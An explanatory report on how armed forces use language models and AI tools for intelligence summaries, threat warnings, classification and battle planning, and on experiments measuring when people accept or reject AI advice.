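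## Language models and software agents that handle intelligence reports

Much intelligence consists of text, such as intercepted messages, interviews with informants and other analysts' reports. Armed forces now use language models to summarise it. They also use software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to rewrite reports and send them to the people who need them. Supervisors of these tools have to check the output against the source text, which is often very long, whereas drone operators can look at the picture behind each detection.

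### Checking a summary against its sources

Suppose a language model summarises 40 overnight reports about an enemy's air defences. One sentence in the summary reads, "Two missile launchers are at the warehouse north of the river." To check it, an analyst has to find the original report, see whether it places launchers there and judge how reliable it is. The source might be an informant who had heard about the launchers two days earlier. The sentence would then mislead a commander despite having a genuine source, because it omits that the information is secondhand and two days old.

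An omission is harder to catch because it doesn't make any sentence in the summary look wrong. If the summary leaves out another report's description of the launchers as wooden decoys, the analyst can find the omission only by reading the other reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Suppose a tool summarizes 40 two-page reports in 12 claims and leaves out a report about decoys. If tracing each claim takes three minutes, the analyst can check all 12 in 36 minutes. Reading all 40 reports at two minutes a page would take 160 minutes. Reading five at random would take only 20 minutes, but there is just a one in eight chance that the report about decoys would be among them. Samples like this can show how often a tool leaves things out, but they offer little protection against an omission in a particular summary.

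Citations help analysts trace a claim to the report behind it faster, but they don't lead analysts to reports that the model ignored. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes staff learning to use Gemini Notebook, a research assistant that bases its answers on documents the user supplies and cites them.

### The standards for human analysts

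The United States already has rules for written intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets them out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. They apply to every analytic product and do not mention AI, so a model's draft has to meet the same requirements as an analyst's.

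| Requirement in Directive 203 | How a summary can fail it | What a reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources, including their age | An old rumour appears as a current fact | The original report and its date |
| Explain uncertainty | "Likely" becomes "very likely", or disappears | The original wording |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | An analyst's guess appears as something a sensor observed | The passage that contains the guess |
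| Acknowledge contrary information and alternatives | The report about the decoys is missing | All the reports, or a reliable search for conflicts |
| Explain changes from earlier analysis | Today's summary contradicts yesterday's without comment | Yesterday's summary |

In the directive, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%. A summary can misstate a probability even when it copies these words correctly. Suppose analysts judge in one report that a missile battery has likely reached the warehouse, and in another that a battery there would likely be ready to fire. If "likely" means 70% in both, the chance that a battery is there and ready is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If a model merges the two judgments into "a battery at the warehouse is likely ready to fire," a commander may treat a roughly even chance as a probable threat.

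Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. An analyst might write that the battery will probably move tonight, then add in a second sentence that confidence is low because the judgment rests on one informant. A model could shorten this to "low confidence that the battery will move tonight", which sounds as though the battery will probably stay. To prevent this confusion, the directive forbids combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence.

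A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers source descriptors, which are notes on where information came from and how far to trust it. If a writer substantially changes a descriptor, the product must indicate the change and give the reason. A model that shortens "an informant with second-hand access" to "an informant" removes the reason for doubt, and under this rule the reader should be able to see the change. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, explains that the directive also requires a numbered citation wherever a specific judgment depends on a source.

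ODNI also requires analysis to reach its users in time for them to act, so a careful summary that arrives after a convoy has left does not meet its standards. Timeliness is the best argument for using language models to summarize reports, because a unit without enough analysts may otherwise get no summary at all.

### The Marine Corps: from written summaries to data entry

Marines tried language models for intelligence work during a Pacific deployment in 2024. *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (O'Donnell, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that one officer of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit used them to translate and summarise foreign news. Another used AI to help write intelligence reports for commanders, and said the unit still had to validate the sources. Marines can usually check a summary against the original news article, but this is much harder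 when the source is an intercept they lack permission to read.

*Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) describes the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), which runs inside the Maven Smart System. Since 7 July 2026, all Marine units have had to use ODIN to report their operations and activities. They enter separate pieces of data instead of writing a narrative, and AI tools combine the entries on a dashboard for commanders. These reports are mainly about the Marines' own forces, but commanders need them alongside intelligence about the enemy.

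Structured entries are easier to check than prose. If the dashboard lists 12 working vehicles for a unit, a staff officer can look up the entry and ask the unit that made it. But a form can lose a caveat before any AI processes it. A Marine might report that a bridge is open, although an engineer doubts it would hold a loaded truck. If the form offers only "open" and "closed", the commander will see "open", and the doubt will not be in the data. A comments field would preserve the doubt, provided the dashboard displays the comments.

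A dashboard can also make old information look current. The Marine Corps promises commanders updates in nearly real time, but if a unit loses its connection, its last entry may stay on the screen for hours. A timestamp beside each entry would help. The officials Terrill quotes expect ODIN to save time and paperwork but give no figures for its accuracy.

### A label for intelligence that no person has touched

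The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps for the US government, circulates some products without human involvement. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency surrounds them with a template bearing the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. A matrix in the template shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product or both. Software fills in the matrix for each product.

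Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the agency when it introduced the label, said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know when a product is entirely machine-made so that they can ask more questions. Israel's military leaders reportedly lacked this information in Gaza. The label also fits Directive 203, which requires products to describe their sources and methods.

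As Whitworth described it, the template doesn't show how often machine-generated products are wrong. A commander who sees "machine-generated" on an image report could reject a good warning or, after a few hundred uneventful reports, stop noticing the label. An error rate for similar images or the name of an analyst who could take a second look would be more useful. The agency has not released the template, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes either.

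Whitworth also said that people may need to double-check a model's work in targeting, warning and safety of navigation. In the war with Iran, another part of the US military automated a warning system that left people almost no time to check its work.

### Threat data for aircrews over Iran

Air Force Special Operations Command flies Reaper drones and crewed aircraft. Its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told a Senate subcommittee in May that on the first day of the war, the command realised its aircraft were in danger from Iranian defences. National intelligence agencies held Top Secret information about the threats, but people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

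The US government classifies information as Top Secret when its exposure could do exceptionally grave damage, often by revealing how an agency obtained it. Before Top Secret information could go to the cockpits, someone had to prepare a version at the lower level of Secret. US agencies have long written these versions by hand. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a directive on "tearline" reports, named after the line that separates the less sensitive text from the rest.

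Conley said that nine crew members used AI "bots" to convert the data to Secret and make it available in the cockpits within two to three seconds. He did not explain how the bots worked, but an invented example shows what the conversion involves. The Top Secret record might include an intercepted call at 14:02 suggesting that a missile battery has moved to a particular farm, with a note that the battery may be a decoy. A suitable Secret version would mark a possible missile battery within two kilometres of a point near the farm, as of 14:02. This version omits the call and makes the location less precise, but keeps the time and the uncertainty about the battery.

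The time saved matters because an aircraft flying at 360 kilometres an hour covers only 300 metres in three seconds, but 120 to 180 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, which is far enough to enter the range of a battery that its crew does not know about.

### Supervision in three seconds

Conley said that the tool put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". A person on the loop is supposed to be able to stop the system, but nobody can read a warning, compare it with the Top Secret original and cancel it in three seconds. Supervisors could still watch for signs of failure and shut the tool down, check some messages after it had sent them, or review only those it held back as doubtful. Conley did not say which of these his team did.

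The third option makes good use of a small team. Suppose the tool handles 1,000 messages an hour and holds back 5% of them for review. With all nine people on duty, one person can spend nearly 11 minutes on each of those 50 messages, while the other 950 go out in seconds. As with any sorting, the danger is that a bad message will look routine and go out without review.

People therefore have to exercise most of their judgment beforehand, when they set the rules. Someone with the authority to release intelligence has to decide which kinds of threat may be reported at the Secret level, which details the tool must remove, how precisely it may give a location and which crews may receive the report. The rules should also preserve details the crew needs, such as the time of the report and any doubt about it. A bad rule repeats its error in every message it covers, unlike a person's bad decision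 about a single message.

| Error | Who could notice it | When a correction still helps |
|---|---|---|
| A leak: the warning reveals how an agency got the information | Someone who can see the Top Secret original | Before it goes out; afterwards, staff can only delete copies and limit the damage |
| A lost caveat: a possible battery becomes a definite one | Someone comparing the two versions | Until the crew acts on the warning |
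| A false warning: there is no battery | An analyst with newer information | Until the crew turns away or abandons its task |
| A missing warning: a known battery never reaches the display | Someone comparing the Top Secret picture with the crew's | Until the aircraft comes within range |

A supervisor on the loop could catch the middle two in time. A crew flying at 360 kilometres an hour takes more than eight minutes to reach a battery 50 kilometres ahead, so an analyst who notices within two minutes that the warning has lost a caveat can still send a correction. A false warning usually causes a detour, though the harm could be much greater if the aircraft was on its way to rescue someone.

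The safest design for preventing leaks lets the tool copy only a few approved fields, such as the type of threat, its rough position, the time and the degree of certainty, and blocks free text. Even these fields can reveal how the intelligence was collected. If a warning always appears two minutes after a battery's crew makes a phone call, an enemy who obtains enough of the warnings could work out that somebody is listening to the phones. Checking each message separately would not detect this problem.

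A missing warning is the hardest error for a supervisor to notice, because nothing appears among the outgoing messages. But software could compare the threats on the Top Secret map with those that crews received and flag any difference. This is much easier than finding an omission in a written summary, because the software only has to check whether each missile battery appears on both maps.

### Whether the tool saved aircraft

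Conley told the senators that his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days. The data are not public, and Conley's own team built the tool. The claim is plausible, since crews who know about a missile battery can fly around it. But a crew might have avoided the battery without the tool, or the battery might not have fired.

Seck notes that hostile fire had downed two US aircraft over Iran by then, an F-15E and an A-10. Both were crewed, so this count is weak evidence about the Reapers, which Conley had named first among the aircraft at risk. Conley's *Statement for the Record* (2026) acknowledges combat losses in a passage about the Reaper force but gives no number. Comparing losses before and after the tool's introduction would not work either, because the command began using it on the first day.

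The command could test the claim with its own logs. For each warning, analysts could work out whether the aircraft would have come within the battery's range during the 20 to 30 minutes that a manual message would have taken. The tool's speed could have mattered only in those cases, so their number would be an upper limit on the number of aircraft saved, though not every case would be a save.

In the written statement, Conley also credits another of the command's platforms, which processes drone video, with cutting the time from detection to engagement from hours to seconds. Conley writes that the platform pairs AI with trained people but does not explain what they do in those seconds. Their role matters more here than it does for a warning that, on most flights, can at worst cause a detour.

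### AI and the decision to classify

The Pentagon now plans to use AI earlier in the process, when officials decide how secret a piece of information is. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that in October Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to begin within six months, using the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made.

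The existing manual process does not set a high standard for AI to beat. An Air Force notice in August described outdated documents, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Over-classification can itself be dangerous because it may keep a warning from an ally who needs it.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such mistakes but could also misclassify information faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together a secret from several harmless releases, or get shared information from an ally with weaker security. The trial also matters for conversion tools like the one used over Iran, because if ACME wrongly marks a detail as Secret, such a tool could follow its rules correctly and still send that detail to every cockpit.

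### The missing error rates

None of the organisations involved appears to have published a measured error rate for these tools. Even the Air Force gave no figure when it complained about manual classification. The public figures cover speed and use, such as the two to three seconds over Iran.

A useful test of a summary would need to measure both the share of its claims that the sources support and the share of important points it omits, much like precision and misses for a detector. Suppose the sources support 19 of a summary's 20 claims, but the summary includes only seven of the ten points that a commander needed. Its claims are 95% accurate, but it omits 30% of the needed points, which checking the claims alone would not reveal.

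Such a test could use the existing review process under Directive 203. ODNI already requires every agency to review its products regularly against the directive's standards. Reviewers could grade reports without knowing whether an analyst or a model wrote them, after reading all the source material for a sample of the reports. This would also show how often people leave out important points, which reviewers need to know to judge the models fairly.

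Measuring rare errors requires large samples. If reviewers check 300 converted warnings and find no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a tool that sends 1,000 messages an hour would leak about ten times an hour. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 messages without finding a leak.

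### Training and permissions for agents

The Air Force wants its people to use far more of this software. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink calls for moving from deliberate experiments to organisation-wide use and tells leaders to dismantle barriers. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

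GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI site, has reached 1.5 million users, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). Instructors at the Tinker workshop told staff that they remained accountable for verifying the tools' output. That rule is reasonable for a budget officer who has an afternoon to check a document, but it would be unfair to someone supervising messages that leave in three seconds. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND for certificates that build AI skills over time. Courses for these certificates could include practice with flawed summaries, so that trainees learn to look for missing caveats.

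People disagree about how much freedom an agent's permissions should allow. Nichols, a former commander of airmen at Fort Meade, argues in a War on the Rocks essay that people should command agents as they command subordinates, by explaining the intent behind a task. An agent that understands why a crew needs a warning might handle a case that the rules don't cover. However, a supervisor can check a rule such as "never include the source" before the agent starts work, but can learn how the agent interprets a general aim only by seeing what it does.

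Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, prefers to start with narrow tasks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that operators can second-guess an AI system if the task is simple enough for them to know roughly what the answer should look like. At a February 2026 conference panel, transcribed in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), he compared the growth of trust to drivers' experience with navigation apps. Drivers who ignored the app and got stuck behind a wreck eventually learned to follow it. Intelligence staff get less of this feedback because they may never find out whether a missile battery was really where a report placed it.

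Shannon Pallone, who manages battle-management programmes for the Space Force, told the same panel that her team had to remove the automation from one system because battle managers could not explain to their superiors why it had recommended a course of action. She said the automation could go back in once people understood how the system reached its answers. She did not regret including it from the start, since removing it was easier than adding it later would have been.

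Colonel Tim Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, warned against waiting for perfection. His team runs thousands of simulated tests of the software for drones that fly alongside fighters before a real flight, and pilots can review which inputs led to each command. The pilots at first asked for more information about what the drones were doing, then for less as they got used to them. This change may reflect justified trust in a well-tested system or automation bias, and the two would be hard to tell apart until something went wrong.

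A unit could expand an intelligence agent's permissions in similar steps as it proves reliable. The agent might first read reports and draft warnings, then send routine warnings, and only later convert Top Secret material without approval. Conley's team had no time for this because its aircraft were already in danger when it started using the bots. In peacetime, the Air Force could run the same tool on old threat data containing deliberate errors to find out which errors the nine people on the loop would catch.

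## The West Point experiment on accepting and rejecting AI advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, advice that was deliberately wrong about half the time, and recorded when the cadets followed it. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 members of the public who did the same task in 2022.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

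Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five clear images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft in ten timed rounds. The last five rounds were harder because they hid one of the three features completely.

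After each answer, a supposed teammate offered a second opinion. The survey varied at random whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In about one in nine rounds, they read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

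A cadet might answer "enemy" and then read that an AI has identified the aircraft as friendly. Switching to "friendly" is an error of commission if the aircraft is an enemy, while sticking with "enemy" means rejecting good advice if it is friendly. Kahn and colleagues counted both errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check those images against the guide.

### Two ways to count the errors

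The first three rows below are the published counts. The others assume that exactly half the advice was wrong.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice | 258 | 796 |
| Share of those rounds in which they followed it | 8% | 18% |
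| Share of correct-advice rounds without a switch | 89% | 90% |

The published rates of following wrong advice, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Dividing by the wrong-advice rounds alone roughly doubles both rates. The paper's adjusted estimates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, are also higher because they come from a statistical model that covers only those rounds. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. These higher figures are a better guide to how often people follow an AI's advice when it is wrong. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

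### Agreement counted as aversion

The 44.4% and 45.1% are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call them rates of algorithm aversion, but they seem to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. Cadets kept their answer in 229 of about 258 rounds with correct advice. If all 229 were rejections, their first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those rounds, yet they had got 77% right during practice.

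By this measure, someone who identified every aircraft correctly and ignored all advice would count as averse in every round with correct advice. That is about 50% of all rounds, a worse score than either group's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but they don't discuss how it would score someone who made no mistakes.

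A better measure would cover only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the first answer. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, there were about 59 such rounds. Cadets switched in 29 of them, so they rejected about half the corrections. If time pressure reduced their accuracy to 60%, there were about 103 such rounds and they rejected 72% of the corrections. The public's rate is even less certain, because their practice scores averaged 52%, barely better than guessing, and their accuracy may have improved later. The nearly equal published rates therefore don't show that the two groups were equally averse to AI advice. The researchers recorded every first answer, so they could settle this by counting the rounds in which correct advice contradicted it.

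Cadets were probably more likely to reject a good correction than to accept a bad one. If 77% of their first answers were right, they gave up a right answer only about 10% of the time when given wrong advice. With a reliable adviser, rejecting good corrections would cause more errors than accepting bad ones. Suppose cadets with these habits identify 1,000 aircraft, and an AI that is right 90% of the time comments on each answer. They start with 770 right answers, lose about 8 by following wrong advice and gain about 100 by accepting corrections. They miss another 100 or so by refusing corrections. But some errors may be more serious than others. One of the eight could be a friendly jet labelled as an enemy, the mistake that Patriot and Aegis crews made.

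### Tested advisers and untested ones

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a person (6.1%) made hardly any difference. The public switched more often, in 11.6% of rounds, and neither the testing description nor the type of adviser had a significant effect on them. The paper's summary statistics give rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures.

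Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the testing label as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be true in service if the testing was thorough and resembled field conditions. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the label did not indicate its accuracy. An operator who responded to such labels in the same way would rely too much on a detector that had passed its tests in the desert but was now being used in snow.

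### Why the cadets followed less wrong advice

The experiment didn't test the effect of training, because all the cadets had West Point's training. Defense One (2026) nevertheless reported the study as showing that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference, but they think it probably helped, since every cadet learns about military technology and responsible decision-making, and West Point teaches the fundamentals of AI.

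The cadets scored higher than the public on the paper's index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.25. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that AI was more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed. But the index did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after the statistical model controlled for the index, so something else about the cadets may have mattered more.

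Several things could explain the difference between the cadets and the public sample. The researchers matched the public sample on age and university education, but its members came from nine countries and 57% were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The public sample also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of judging the images, but less true of people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice. The cadets were also better at the task, and people who know the answer can more easily ignore advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but these were based on five images, which give only a rough measure of skill.

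The cadets were students in a compulsory international relations course, not working analysts. They earned a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points for a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and 236 of the 529 invited completed it. An analyst watches a screen for hours and may see a detector identify hundreds of objects correctly before it makes a mistake. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8% could therefore understate how often they would follow the rare mistakes of a system they trusted.

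The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher that a detector hasn't marked. Every round showed participants an aircraft to identify, and they couldn't revise their answer when they received no advice.

### The same task in nine countries

The public sample came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and those who knew most to trust it about as much as it deserved. The results followed that pattern. Holding other factors constant, the share who switched after AI advice was 20% among people with the least AI background, rose to 25% with more background, and then fell to 16% among those with the most.

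A person who switches more often isn't necessarily more biased, because some switches correct mistakes. Among people who did poorly during practice, those with little AI background replaced a wrong answer with a right one in only about half of their switches after AI advice, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most AI background. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped people decide when to follow its advice, though people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways too.

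This doesn't necessarily conflict with the West Point result, in which AI background had no significant effect. The statistical model tested for a steady rise or fall, and could miss a rise followed by a fall.

The larger sample also responded differently to the adviser's description. People switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, but they preferred an AI still in testing to a human analyst still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer errors than a novice. The testing label had little effect on people who distrusted AI in general, so publishing a detector's test results might not persuade a sceptical analyst.

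### Approving a strike

People may treat an algorithm differently when lives are at stake than in a survey, where misidentifying an aircraft harms nobody. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. The gap was widest when many civilians were likely to die. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

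This seems to contradict the accounts of Lavender, in which officers approved targets in 20 seconds, but the conditions were different. Participants in the experiment were free to refuse, whereas Abraham's sources described superiors demanding targets and a rule that required little checking. Even a reluctant officer may approve a strike under those conditions. Participants may also be more careful than usual when they know that researchers are watching.

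The preference for human sources may not be a mistake either. It would be algorithm aversion only if the software's information were at least as good as theirs. An officer who hesitates to kill civilians on a computer's recommendation may be reasonably cautious about a system they don't understand.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust military AI. Each officer rated nine imaginary systems in a large war. The descriptions combined features at random, including the system's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and effect on casualties, so Lushenko could estimate each feature's effect on trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Officers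 trusted AI slightly more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. The number of civilian casualties had the largest effect, and the highest toll reduced average trust to 0.47.

These officers were more experienced than the cadets and also gave weight to signs of accuracy. But in October 2023, Lushenko asked them about trust and did not test whether they would follow wrong advice. An officer might distrust autonomous weapons and still confirm a run of false detections at the end of a long shift. The descriptions also included casualties, which an officer deciding on a strike can only estimate.

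### Planning routes to collect intelligence

*Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (Frame, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) tested an aid for planning rather than identification. Participants chose routes for two trucks that had to collect intelligence at different places, some far apart or accessible only at certain times.

In the first experiment, each map showed a pair of routes, one for each truck, and participants picked the best pair. Those who used the aid tended to rely more on rules of thumb, which led them to better routes. A planner might, for example, discard every route that missed a deadline before comparing distances. In the second experiment, each map showed a single route, and participants picked the best two, one after the other. The aid directly improved their choices and reduced the workload they reported.

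The first result shows that using a simpler method isn't always a sign of complacency, because it can help people concentrate on what matters. The second suggests that an aid can save effort without making decisions worse. Neither result shows how people would respond if the aid recommended a bad route, for example because its data didn't include a bridge closure.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

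Several experiments have tested whether people use a system better when it shows the basis for its advice. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between human and software sources. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security, the detailed version gave three points of source data. The added detail made participants more willing to act on the software's information, which is an improvement only if the recommended strikes are sound. In the drone-planning experiment by Mercado and colleagues, operators did better when they could see an agent's reasons, because they had outside information that exposed its mistakes.

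In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants tried to work out which ship was hostile from its movements. They spent time on the aid's reasoning but were no more accurate than with its advice alone. When they picked the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, so the explanation may have covered the part they already found easy. They also had to remember each ship's earlier moves, which may have left little attention for reading. An explanation is most likely to help if it contains something the operator can check and would not otherwise notice.

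The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations in which participants made moral decisions about using lethal force. The findings suggest that people don't always take an AI aid's information into account, so adding information about civilians to a display may not affect the decision.

Another possible remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify a system's output independently. The aircraft experiments required every participant to judge first, so they can't show how much it helped. Most detectors, however, draw the box before the analyst has formed an opinion. A unit could compare the two methods by hiding the boxes on a random sample of images until the analyst has marked those images.

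In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that armed forces are well placed to reduce over-reliance because they control their users' training, procedures and equipment tests. The right training may sometimes teach users not to intervene. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

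Kahn's case for training is plausible, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of training. A direct test would randomly assign analysts to ordinary instruction or to practice with a system's typical mistakes, then give both groups the same unfamiliar images. Some images should have wrong labels, and others should contain targets the detector missed. Researchers would also need to count how many correct detections each group rejected, because training that made analysts suspicious of everything the system reported would reduce automation bias too.

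## Plans drafted by AI: the Air Force's DASH trials and military logistics

Every aircraft in the West Point experiment was either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong. Plans are harder to mark, since several may work, the best one may depend on how much risk the commander will accept, and one that looks sound can fail because the software lacked relevant information. Armed forces now use AI to help plan air missions and supply movements, and the US Air Force has run a series of trials comparing plans made by its staff with plans made by software.

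### Stating the problem

Planning software needs an objective, such as delivering ammunition as early as possible, and hard limits that no plan may break, such as the fuel, time and aircraft available. It uses preferences to choose among the plans that satisfy those limits. Someone also has to state the acceptable risk, for example how high a chance of losing a truck the commander will tolerate.

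Suppose six trucks have to take ammunition to a brigade by 18:00. They can leave at 08:00, and each weighs 25 tonnes when loaded. The commander will accept a 5% chance of losing a truck. There are three possible routes.

| Route | Driving time | Chance of losing a truck | Weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge road | 3 hours | 3% | 20 tonnes |
| Valley road | 4 hours | 8% | None |
| Mountain road | 7 hours | 2% | None |

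The trucks are too heavy for the bridge, and the valley is too dangerous. That leaves the mountain road, which gets the ammunition there at 15:00.

If the planner forgets to enter the bridge's weight limit, the software recommends the bridge road, with arrival at 11:00. The convoy reaches the bridge after two hours, turns round, gets back to the depot at noon and takes the mountain road. It arrives at 19:00, an hour late. The software solved the problem it was given, so the screen would show no sign of trouble. The omission also makes the plan more attractive, because ignoring a limit often makes a plan faster.

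A planner can also treat risk as a preference by converting it into hours of delay. If each percentage point of risk counts as one hour, the valley scores 4 + 8 = 12 and the mountain 7 + 2 = 9, so the software chooses the mountain for its lower score. At half an hour per point, both score 8, and at anything less the software chooses the valley. An officer who enters 0.4 has accepted four times the risk to save three hours, perhaps without realising it. A limit of 5% is much easier for a commander to understand, but it would rule out a plan with a 5.1% risk that saved a whole day.

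Too many limits can rule out every plan. If the deadline were 14:00, none of the three routes would qualify. The software would then be most useful if it showed which limits conflict, so that the commander could choose between a later delivery and a more dangerous road.

### Eight seconds and ten options

DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, is a series of Air Force trials. In each one, software developers spend about two weeks building and adjusting tools for part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a mission. Military crews then use the tools in simulated combat in Las Vegas.

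In the first trial, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools made decisions seven times as fast and tripled the number of valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. But the staff always used AI in the second run, so practice from the first may account for some of the improvement. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with AI.

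In July 2025, DASH-2 tested the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. Six companies and an Air Force software team took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes developers sitting beside battle managers during 45-minute simulations. When an order to deal with a target arrived, the software produced a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The choice could be complicated because a strike might need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them.

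Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the team behind the trials, gave the best-known results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, Claude said it had chosen a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day, when the sensor might not be able to detect the target.

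This is another form of the bridge problem. The weapon, aircraft and target might all match, and only someone who considered the weather would see the mistake. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the necessary checks.

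The reported gain in speed depends on what is measured. The machines took eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which is 120 times as long. Breaking Defense compared options produced per second and found a 400-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast. None of these figures clearly includes the time a person needs to check the options. If an officer took two minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the operators needed to write three of their own. Checking only the top three would take six minutes, making the whole job about two and a half times as fast as before.

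The Department of War's release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could read, so the ranking of solutions largely determines which ones the battle manager considers. The release also says the software was about as accurate as people. It adds that a single correction to one company's algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. The Air Force has not reported testing the corrected algorithm.

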